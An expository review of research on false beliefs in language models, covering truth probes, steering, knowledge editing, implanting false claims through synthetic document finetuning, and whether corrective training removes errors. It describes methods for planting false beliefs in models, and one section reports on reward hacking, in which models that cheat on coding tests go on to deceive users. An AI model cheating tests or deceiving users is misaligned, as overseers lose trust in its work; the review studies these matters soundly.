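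The decline was about as steep on questions the model answered correctly in their original form, so a right answer doesn't guarantee that the model represents the fact robustly. The decline was slight in some subjects, including sociology, but steep in world history after small changes. Adding a "not" caused no decline once researchers trained a new probe.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. That may be too strong, because their tests included typos, which can garble the name a model needs to recognise, and Yoda-style word order, which people rarely use. They chose these changes because natural paraphrases that differ from the training text are hard to generate. Still, the results suggest that a model's internal representation of truth is partly fragmented, with some of it shared across subjects and much of it dependent on the wording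 and the task.

Unfamiliar subject matter can also change which statements a model accepts as true. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge true statements after showing them 100 other statements. When those were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean, generally had less effect. But a hundred nonsense sentences might also lead a model to respond as if it were playing a game in which ordinary facts don't apply.

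Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which they relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained the probe. The new probe no longer classified some true statements as true. The model's activations didn't change, so the result shows how the model represents true and invented statements relative to each other, but not whether its answers would change.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* comes closer to studying relational structure, because it uses probes to study how beliefs bear on one another. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile. To measure this fragility, the researchers trained a probe on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". For each claim *P* that a model accepted, they substituted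 the other claims it hadn't rejected for *x* and counted how many left *P* above the threshold for belief.

A claim's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. Different models tended to have unusually fragile beliefs about the same things. At most 0.21% of pairs of probabilities obeyed all the rules exactly, but adjustments of 1.5 to 6 percentage points would typically have made them fit. The link with behaviour is less certain, because although less stable beliefs usually moved more under challenge, the margin of error included no difference in 24 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. False beliefs can also be stable, so researchers could use this method to study misconceptions too.

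### What else a probe might detect

People write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Japan", so a probe may detect plausibility, or agreement with common text, instead of truth. For example, Poulis and colleagues found that from layer 4 of Llama, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities sorted other plain sentences into true and false almost perfectly. But up to layer 10, it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near zero. We'd expect this if the probe had only learned which cities go with which countries, because "Paris is not in France" contains a familiar pair but is false.

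The same kind of probe handled both kinds of sentence well in the middle layers, so the activations there contain more than a familiar pairing of names. This is good evidence for simple facts, but it doesn't settle the question for popular myths, where the truth differs from what people usually write. A probe trained only on undisputed facts can't learn to distinguish the two. If it classifies a myth as true, the model may believe the myth, or the probe may be detecting the myth's popularity.

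Training a probe on *TruthfulQA* doesn't fully solve this. Haller and colleagues' probes separated its true and false answers well above chance, but Namjoo and colleagues found that surface features alone could often identify the right answers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that models encode truthfulness in two ways, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and another that draws on the answer alone. The second could include how plausible an answer sounds, which may be a reason to take the problem of surface features seriously.

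According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, those states may look much the same when the model recalls a false association as when it recalls a fact. This might explain why Orgad and colleagues' probes performed poorly on consistent errors.

A probe that detected only a model's confidence might separate answers to easy questions from answers to hard ones, but Gekhman and colleagues compared different answers to the same question. To rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", a probe needs information about the particular answers, though some of that information could be how plausible each one is.

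Another objection is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. The usual reply is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, a method called steering. Simhi and colleagues tried this in *HACK*, their study of errors on questions that models could sometimes answer. They averaged a model's activations for right answers and for wrong ones, and added the difference to its activations while it answered new questions:

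new activations = old activations + *α* × (average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. On TriviaQA, steering corrected about 13 to 21% of the errors on questions the model could answer with a different prompt, but only 5 to 7% on questions it had never answered correctly. The activations therefore do affect the answer, and steering helps more when the model has already stored the right one. However, most errors remained even in the first group.

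Simhi and colleagues also found that a probe trained to detect errors under one introduction worked almost as well under others, although the errors were often on different questions. They think the errors share an underlying mechanism. That is plausible, but errors can share a detectable sign without coming from the same false idea.

Ying and colleagues' results make it less likely that models rely on a general truth direction. The researchers steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth improved the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Steering had almost no effect when the model already favoured the wrong answer.

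They suggest that a probe may combine several specific directions into a general one, and that only the specific directions affect what the model does. A general probe could then help detect errors but not correct them.

### What a false theory would look like inside a model

Steering a model's activations towards truth could correct many unrelated errors at once, so its success wouldn't show that the model holds a false theory. To show that, researchers would need to find a representation of the false idea itself, then demonstrate that it causes errors across many contexts and that removing it corrects them together.

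Suppose a model seems to have an impetus theory. Researchers could look for a direction in its activations that predicts impetus answers to questions about thrown balls, then remove that direction and ask about toy cars, pendulums and objects in deep space. As in a correction test, the removal should eliminate all the errors if they come from one theory, but only the errors about balls if the model has a fragment. Putting the direction back, or adding it to a model that answers correctly, should produce the errors.

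The experiment would also need controls. Removing a random direction of the same size shouldn't have the same effect, and the model's errors about history should stay the same. Its answers to physics questions unrelated to impetus shouldn't get worse.

Parts of this are already possible. Ying and colleagues erased all the information a simple probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, and new probes for that kind then did no better than chance. But they tested the effect only on other probes, not on the model's answers. Sandoval's repair of the decimal error did change a model's answers, but it worked for only one of the two pairs that went wrong, so it didn't remove a cause shared by both.

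The steering experiments can't show whether a model's errors come from a coherent false theory, because they used separate trivia questions that no single theory would answer. Failing to find such a theory with probes wouldn't rule one out. Most of these probes test for a linear boundary between true and false statements, and a model could store a theory in a more complicated form or spread it over several layers. The search would be easier if researchers knew exactly which false claim the model had learned, for instance because they had implanted it themselves.

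## Implanted facts as a test of how deep a belief can go

When researchers implant a false claim, they know what they taught the model and how it answered beforehand. They can also choose a claim with many consequences and test how far it affects the model's other answers. A model that only repeats the claim has learned an isolated falsehood, but if its advice, calculations and explanations change to match, it has something much closer to a coherent misconception.

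Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact in a trained model, either by altering selected weights or by training the model further.

### Changing one fact

Weight editing treats part of the model as a lookup table. When a model processes "The capital of France", the activations at "France" serve as a key, *k*. A matrix of weights, *W*, turns the key into a value that helps the model produce "Paris". To get "Rome" instead, the editing program finds a value *v* that leads to "Rome". It then looks for a change to the weights, Δ, that comes as close as possible to satisfying both of these equations:

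(*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*

Δ*K* = 0

*K* contains the keys from a large sample of other text, so making Δ*K* zero leaves the model's processing of that text unchanged. The editing method AlphaEdit works roughly this way. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Believe It or Not*, taking the other text from Wikipedia.

But changing one fact usually means that others should change too. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it names Carl instead of Ben as Anna's husband. The model should then also answer that Carl's wife is Anna and that Anna's mother-in-law is Carl's mother, even if the question uses Anna's nickname. Anna's birthplace should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and built a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. They found that prominent editing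 methods often failed to make these changes consistently.

This failure is only weak evidence of shallow knowledge, since the reversal curse shows that genuine facts often don't spread either.

Sometimes even the edited fact doesn't change. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tried 100 edits from RippleEdits on models that fill in missing words instead of always predicting the next one. A version of MEMIT, the method AlphaEdit builds on, often failed when a name was several tokens long. A correction helped a lot, but the results don't show whether it also improved the related facts, because the corrected and uncorrected versions succeeded on different edits.

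### Describing a whole false world

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model could believe an implanted claim as deeply as one it learned in pretraining. They measured this "belief depth" by how far the claim generalises, how well it withstands challenge, and whether the model represents it internally like genuine knowledge. They used 24 claims at four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example | Conflict with what the model already knows |
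|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing in the training text contradicts it |

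(The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends.)

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A claim alone leaves too much unspecified. For instance, if gravity followed an inverse-cube law, it isn't obvious whether a year on Earth would be a different length.

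They then tried to implant each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For prompting, Anthropic's Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one. For weight editing, they broke the description into single-sentence facts and used AlphaEdit to write these into the model's weights. For synthetic document finetuning, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and trained the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web texts. The web texts helped keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations, as did a tag at the start of each generated document, which the model saw but wasn't trained to produce.

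| | Prompting | Weight editing | Synthetic document finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do practical tasks and estimates reflect the claim? | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Does the claim survive scrutiny and debate? | Often not | No | Usually |
| Does a standard truth probe classify it as true? | Usually | Less often | Usually |

The egregious claims were the main exception. Even synthetic document finetuning often produced beliefs about them that gave way under scrutiny.

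Weight editing did badly partly because the claims were complicated. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't specify which amendment, so the model can't connect it to the rest of the story. A longer sentence can specify the amendment, but the key then mixes the subject with all the words before it. AlphaEdit was designed for simple facts, so this was a hard test for it, but giving it many more versions of each sentence didn't reliably help.

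### How the claims held up

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues set the model practical tasks, asked about consequences of the claim without mentioning it, and asked for rough numerical estimates that depended on it. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one. The scores exclude ambiguous responses. For the estimates, the judge's instructions also counted a response as ambiguous if it mentioned no details specific to either version. A high score therefore means that most of the responses that clearly fitted one version fitted the false one, but not necessarily that the claim came up often.

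The implanted claims also carried over to other languages. After training only on English documents, models gave answers in line with the false claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as in English. This is hard to explain if the models had only memorised English sentences.

The Kansas claim shows how the three methods differ when the models are challenged. Voters rejected the amendment with 59% against, but the implanted story is that it passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to common sense and what it actually believed. The prompted and edited models then answered correctly that the amendment had failed, while the model trained on synthetic documents still answered that it had passed and gave the invented margin.

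That model also kept to the story through a four-turn debate with another model, though the debate was less demanding than it might sound. In the published transcript, the opponent never gives the actual result and mostly makes the poor argument that such a narrow vote couldn't have had such large consequences.

Stronger evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, models often abandoned the false one. But the original Llama model, which had the right answer stored, also tended to accept a false account when the search returned one. So accepting a search result is not good evidence that a model never believed the claim it gave up.

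More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that training may not have taught models to question their own firmly held beliefs, so a future model could behave differently.

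### What makes an implanted claim spread

The best predictor of success was how plausible the claim was to the model beforehand. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false answer, and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The model's plausibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 were much less informative.

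The variety of the documents also mattered. In one comparison, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were, with one set consisting entirely of paraphrases of the same description. Models trained on the paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim almost as well as models trained on more varied documents, but were much worse at using the claim in estimates and at reasoning about its consequences.

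The same false claim can become either a fairly isolated answer or part of a wider set of ideas, depending on the range of training texts that contain it. Slocum and colleagues think that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with its other knowledge. A less interesting possibility is that varied documents spell out more of the claim's consequences, so the model has less to infer.

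The apparent authority of the documents mattered surprisingly little. Replacing invented experts with real institutions, or removing the experts, had no clear effect. Even a notice at the top of every document, warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims. The model still learned the more plausible ones, although it could recognise the warning when asked about it.

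### A hot oven and a law of gravity

One of the implanted claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). Slocum and colleagues class this as egregious, though it's much easier to believe than some of the others, such as the claim that bees break the sound barrier.

They asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The higher temperature affected its answers in all three areas. Getting from temperature to maintenance spending takes several steps, since a hotter oven may wear out sooner and so cost more to maintain.

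The model can accept the implanted temperature without forgetting the usual one. In one transcript, Qwen3-32B mentions that 350°F is common advice, considers both temperatures, and still settles on 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. This resembles a person who knows the common view and disagrees with it.

The cake example is good evidence that a false claim can shape many other answers. It's less clear how many of those answers the model inferred from the claim. The documents came from a description that already included consequences of the claim, and some documents may have covered ovens or safety. To find out, researchers could remove every document that mentions equipment costs, train the model again, and check whether its cost estimates still change.

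The false law of gravity spread widely too, but it also broke down. Newton's law gives the force between two masses as:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

In the implanted version, the force depends on *r*³, so doubling the distance between two objects divides the force by eight instead of four. After training, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the false law also influenced its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text containing the inverse-cube law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false.

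The request for criticism was leading because it implied that something was wrong. But that can't fully explain the result, because models usually missed the error when the implanted claim was more plausible. Models were also better at finding errors when the researchers attributed the text to a different model. A fair test would also ask the model what was wrong with a passage containing the correct law.

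The gravity model probably stored both laws and used them in different contexts, much as David Lewis used different maps of Princeton. By that standard, the false law was a fragment, although it covered far more situations than Llama's decimal error. An inverse-cube law is also much harder to fit with other knowledge than a hot oven is, because planets, for example, couldn't keep stable orbits under it. The model would have to revise much of its astronomy to make the false law coherent, and training on 40,000 documents apparently didn't bring that about.

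### Does the model represent the claim as true?

A model could learn to act as if a claim were true while representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 statements about which categories real things belong to, such as whether an airline is a company. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims. A claim passed only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

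Most claims passed the standard probe after synthetic document finetuning, except the most egregious ones. Most also passed after prompting, although prompted models readily gave up the same claims when challenged. The probe may therefore detect what a model is treating as true at that moment, which could change with the next instruction. When the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe's results did fall more for prompted models than for those trained on documents.

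Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder with what they call adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics with nothing implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Because the training data included other implanted falsehoods, the probe could learn anything that distinguished them from true statements.

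This time, the probe detected most of the false claims. It missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. For the claims it missed, the researchers found no linear boundary between the implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge.

The model may still have believed the claims that the probe caught. Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". Their synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, because they often presented the claim as unexpected but true. They found that the probe used features related to falsehood and hypothetical situations, but also one related to how normal or typical something is. The probe may therefore have partly detected that the model had learned the claim as surprising, which is compatible with believing it.

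Including true implanted claims should have kept the probe from merely detecting synthetic text. When the researchers left those claims out, the probe detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, so training on synthetic documents leaves traces of its own. But the control works fully only if the true and false documents were otherwise alike, including in how surprising they made their claims sound.

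### Is it belief or role-play?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that implanted beliefs still raise doubts about role-play and context. A model trained on thousands of documents from a fictional world might have learned only to play a character who lives there.

Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they told the original model to pretend that a false claim was true, it gave the false answer to direct questions. But it often dropped that answer when told to scrutinise its reasoning, and gave it much less often when doing so would cause real harm. In the same situations, the models trained on documents held more firmly than the prompted model to subtle claims and to claims about events before the cutoff.

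In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. When they removed the instructions, the model stopped giving the false answers. So learning to pretend has different effects from learning from documents, at least when the pretence is explicit. A character that a model adopts everywhere, without any instruction, would be much harder to rule out. But on the dispositional view of belief, the distinction between such a character and a belief matters less the more contexts the character covers.

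Training on synthetic documents could also make a model more credulous in general. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found signs of this when they trained Qwen3-14B on documents about the habits of AI models. The model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before training and 55% afterwards, although the documents weren't about him. The researchers call this "reality drift".

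A tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used reduced the drift, cutting the trained model's average belief in fictional people and things from 52% to 26%, and in ones the researchers had made up from 59% to 28%. Nutter and colleagues also trained the version of the model from before post-training, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished chatbot. With five false facts, this avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things, while the score for belief in the false facts fell only from 93 to 82 out of 100. General credulity therefore can't explain most of the implanted belief, but researchers who implant a claim should also check whether the model has started to accept unrelated falsehoods.

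### Does the belief affect later learning?

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief shapes what a model learns next, in the way that children's belief in a flat Earth shapes how they understand being told it's round.

Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task. A model that learns to cheat like this on coding problems may start to behave badly in other ways, such as deceiving users. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior. They wondered whether a model that already believed cheating was acceptable would be protected too.

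They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. Evaluations adapted from Slocum and colleagues indicated that the model had adopted the belief. It applied the belief to related tasks and defended it in debate. It also rated its own cheating more favourably. But after further training taught it to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its overall scores for bad behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

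In another experiment, about 19,000 synthetic documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, an association that was weak or absent in the original model. After the model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association that shapes later learning, but may not override one that pretraining has already established.

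That fits the gravity case, in which the model retained the old law alongside the new one. But whether cheating is acceptable is a value judgement, which may work differently from a factual claim. The study also used only one model and one kind of coding task, and the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour just by discussing the two together. Even so, the results show that a model can pass most behavioural tests of belief depth even when the belief doesn't affect later learning as expected.

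*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found less spread even without further training. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. This may be partly because learning a fact about factory farming doesn't require anyone to change their attitude to related issues, whereas anyone who thinks cakes bake at 450°F should set the oven to that temperature.

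### From implanted errors to ordinary ones

The experiments show that a language model can hold a false belief that affects its answers across tasks and languages and survives a good deal of challenge. A model's errors therefore need not be isolated mistakes or guesses. But the researchers created these beliefs under unusually favourable conditions, and ordinary errors may rarely go as deep.

Ordinary text rarely repeats a false claim as consistently as the documents used to implant one. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, and that the documents worked better when they were consistent with one another and stated the claim clearly. Few obscure errors could appear in that many clear, consistent documents. A popular myth might, although many of the texts that mention it would reject it. The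 experiment with warnings suggests that a rejection doesn't always stop a model from learning a claim, but those documents went on to present the claim as true, which a good debunking wouldn't do.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that the implanted claims were also mostly separate facts. Even the law of gravity is a single formula, while a student's impetus theory has to explain what starts a motion, what keeps it going and why it stops. A model that can integrate a false baking temperature might not form a false theory of motion, whether from synthetic documents or ordinary text.

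The same tests could help settle how deep ordinary errors go, because they don't depend on how a model acquired a belief. Researchers could start with a myth that a model already repeats, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They could ask the model to plan a health campaign or estimate how many cases the habit causes, then challenge its answers. If the myth affected those answers as strongly as an implanted claim of similar plausibility, the model would have acquired a deep false belief without anyone deliberately implanting it.

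## Does corrective training change the belief or only the answer?

If a model repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, its developer can train it on the right answer. The model will probably then answer the question correctly, but it would do so even if it had learned only how to answer that one question. Developers therefore have to test the correction in contexts the training didn't cover.

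### Testing a correction

A developer would naturally start by asking the model the trained question and some paraphrases of it. Harder tests include giving the model practical tasks that never mention the myth, arguing against the corrected answer, and probing the model's activations.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a few hundred copies of the question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?", all with the answer no. The invented results below show how the model could then do well on the easy tests and badly on the others. The last column shows results for a similar claim that the model never accepted, that wearing a watch causes arthritis.

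| Test | Knuckles, before training | Knuckles, after training | Watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the trained question | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Right answers to new paraphrases | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Practical tasks completed without relying on the myth | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Right answers that survive a challenge | – | 6 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Probe's probability that the myth is true | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

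This model shows surface compliance. It correctly answers nearly every version of the question of whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis, but it usually still advises against cracking them when a pianist asks how to avoid arthritis. It also usually agrees when a user replies that a doctor told them cracking knuckles does cause arthritis. Corrective training has hardly changed the probe's result.

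The watches column is a control, because models often fail to connect even true facts and may abandon right answers under pressure. Without it, we couldn't tell whether the model abandons its answer about knuckles because it still believes the myth or because it abandons any answer when pressed. The probe would be weak evidence by itself, since it may only detect how often people repeat the claim.

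The developer also needs some questions whose correct answer is yes, such as whether a joint injury can lead to arthritis, because a model that had learned to deny everything about arthritis would pass most of the other tests. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues taught models a single algebra mistake, the models also got worse at equations where the mistake didn't apply. They scored those equations separately from the ones where it did, and a test of a correction also needs separate scores for questions where the correction applies and questions where it doesn't.

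### Replaced, suppressed or withheld

A model that stops giving a false answer may have replaced the false belief, so that its other answers now follow from the new one. It may instead have suppressed the false belief in contexts that resemble the training, while still using it elsewhere. Or it may have learned to answer "I don't know" or decline to discuss the subject.

If a study counts only false answers, all of these look like success. But abstaining can be very different from answering correctly. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, most errors that had looked persistent disappeared once models could answer "I don't know", although the models hadn't learned anything. Abstaining is a good result if the model would otherwise guess, because there is no false idea to replace. If the model has a firm false idea, that idea can still affect its advice to the pianist even when it abstains on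 the direct question.

Researchers can tell abstention from the other outcomes by asking the question again and requiring an answer. Replacement and suppression are harder to tell apart, but it helps to ask about consequences or to train the model briefly back toward the error. If 20 examples bring back the myth about knuckles, but teaching the model that watches cause arthritis takes 500, some of the old idea probably survived the correction. This comparison is only fair if the two claims are about equally plausible, and the watch claim is probably not plausible enough, because Slocum and colleagues found that plausible claims are much easier to implant.

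### Is post-training mostly a matter of style?

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a general reason to expect suppression. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They had turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. If the hypothesis is right, a modest amount of corrective training might change which stored answer a model gives but leave the false one in place.

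The hypothesis was hard to test because it didn't define "knowledge" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, suggest measuring how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well:

*C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = min {length of *P* : score of *P* on *T* ≥ *δ*}

Here *T* is the task, *δ* is the target score, *θ* is the model's weights, and *P* is any program that can run the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a very short program turns a poor score into a good one, the program is too short to contain the ability itself, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

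Some of the programs were very short. On a set of school mathematics problems, three pretrained models initially scored between 3% and 30%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72%. A program that size is about as long as a short paragraph of plain text, which is too short to contain a course in arithmetic. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as evidence for the hypothesis.

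Their results also show that post-training can make an existing ability much easier to reach. After pretraining, the smaller Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score in mathematics. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. Some of this change may be due to the post-training data, which included the practice problems for the same test. The program lengths are also only upper limits, because there is no general way to compute the shortest program.

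The implications for false beliefs are less clear, because models learn myths as well as mathematics in pretraining. Even if a short program brings out the right answer about knuckles, an equally short one might bring out the myth. Researchers could use the same measure to test a correction, by finding the shortest prompt that brings the error back. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only task performance, so their results make suppression plausible but don't demonstrate it.

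Truthfulness may be one of the less superficial effects of post-training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests how much of post-training's effect can come from changing only a model's last step, which turns its final activations into probabilities for the next token. Changing that step made a pretrained model's output safe and free of toxic language, but the model still fell short of the post-trained model in mathematics and on *TruthfulQA*, the test of popular myths.

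Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to call a change superficial only if it affects the last step. A change deep inside the network may still affect only which answer the model selects. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment with imaginary speakers, a small network seemed to work out both the true and the false answer before choosing between them. Training could change that choice without removing either answer.

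### Trained changes that come undone

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) suggests that post-training doesn't fully erase the behaviour it replaces, because a model relearns old behaviour more easily than it learns something new. The researchers took snapshots of a model at successive stages of training, then trained the earlier snapshot on the later one's data and the later snapshot on the earlier one's data. In every model and dataset they tried, training the later snapshot on the earlier one's data gave a lower training loss, which means that the model predicted the text it was learning from more accurately.

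A lower loss could just mean that the earlier text was easier to predict, so a second result is stronger evidence. When the researchers trained post-trained models in the opposite direction, for example on unsafe answers after safety training, the models quickly returned to how they had behaved after pretraining. The researchers call this elasticity, and think it happens because pretraining uses so much more data than post-training.

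More post-training didn't prevent the return. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models with more training in the desired behaviour did better at first but then deteriorated faster. It also reports that the most damaging examples are those in which the new training text differs most from what the post-trained model would have predicted.

This is good evidence of suppression, but it comes mostly from training on how to behave, such as whether to answer a dangerous request. Factual corrections may work differently. A model that reverts to its pretraining behaviour on a popular myth would return to a mixture of the myth and its debunkings, because the pretraining text contains both. How much of a correction is lost may therefore depend on how well that text supports the truth. If factual corrections do behave like safety training, a few documents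 that flatly contradict a correction could undo more of it than many that only touch on the subject.

A model trained on the implanted claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law could still recognise that law as false, so the true idea had survived the training. A false idea learned just as thoroughly in pretraining might survive a correction in the same way.

### Training models to reject falsehoods

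One argument that corrective training changes the belief is that corrections can carry over to claims the model never saw in training. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose training models on small amounts of misinformation with the errors clearly marked. They collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each one with a correction. They then trained four small models on a mix of these and about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers, so that the false claims made up 5% of the examples.

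The models then judged 200 false claims that weren't in the training data. On average, they rejected 76%, up from 46% before training. Their scores on *TruthfulQA* rose from 40% to 53%, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Larger doses helped one model, Mistral-7B, a little more, but at a 20% dose its general knowledge score had fallen by about three points.

Raza and colleagues also trained the model on health claims alone. It then rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of science claims and 62% of political ones. The researchers don't give the scores for each subject before training. If those were near the overall average of 46%, training on health added about 23 points in science and 16 in politics.

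The training can't have taught the models that the 200 new claims were false, because it didn't include those claims. The models may already have had the relevant facts from pretraining and learned to use them when judging a claim. That would be a real improvement, but it would come from better use of existing knowledge, not from replacing a false belief. Or the models may only have learned to reject more claims of any kind.

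The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measured rejection only on false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. This gap is serious because GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 84% of real definitions in the study by Ejaz and colleagues. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that too much of this training could make a model refuse legitimate questions, such as ones about vaccines. The gain on *TruthfulQA* can't separate the explanations either, because a model can often score well there by denying whatever a question assumes. The experiment also didn't include a model trained only on the 30,600 ordinary questions, and that training might account for some of the gain.

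Raza and colleagues argue that misinformation has a recognisable style, which includes phrases like "some experts believe", invented citations and questions that assume something false. They want models to learn to resist these patterns instead of memorising individual corrections. But a model that judged claims by style would reject a true claim that began with "some experts believe" and accept a false one written like a textbook. Testing true and false claims in both styles would show how far the models rely on style.

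The training was meant to reward a model for refusing to engage with a false claim as well as for correcting it, and the results don't distinguish between the two. So some of the rejections could be a form of abstention.

Raza and colleagues point out that a model might correctly answer that the Earth is round and still argue that it is flat when asked to. They call for tests of whether models resist such requests. Those tests would be useful for preventing misinformation but less useful for studying belief, because a debating coach can argue for a flat Earth without believing in it. We would learn more about belief if a corrected model relied on the myth without being asked to.

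Raza and colleagues didn't challenge the corrected answers, ask about their consequences or examine the models' activations. The best evidence that changes made by training can survive challenge comes from implanting false claims in models. Slocum and colleagues' models defended most of the implanted claims in debate and used them in practical tasks, so training after pretraining can change more than style.

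There's no obvious reason a true correction couldn't go as deep, but it would probably take far more text. Raza and colleagues used one correction for each claim, whereas Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a single claim. Those documents also had to be varied, because paraphrases of a single description mainly taught models to answer direct questions. Correcting a myth with hundreds of reworded questions and answers might therefore produce something like the invented model, which answers nearly every direct question about knuckles correctly but still gives the pianist bad advice.

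### Training on a claim together with its denial

A developer could also leave misinformation in the training text and label it as false. The label's effect seems to depend on what follows it. Training a model on a whole document adjusts its weights to make all the words more probable, including those of the false claim. A warning at the top adds more words to predict, but doesn't reverse the training on the rest.

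Slocum and colleagues found that a short warning on every document weakened only the most implausible implanted claims, and stronger warnings did no better. One labeled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", and another explained in several sentences which parts of the document were false. The result was the same when they trained models on conversations with the warning in either the user's question or the reply. When asked, the original model also rated the documents about many of the claims as highly artificial, yet it still learned the claims from them.

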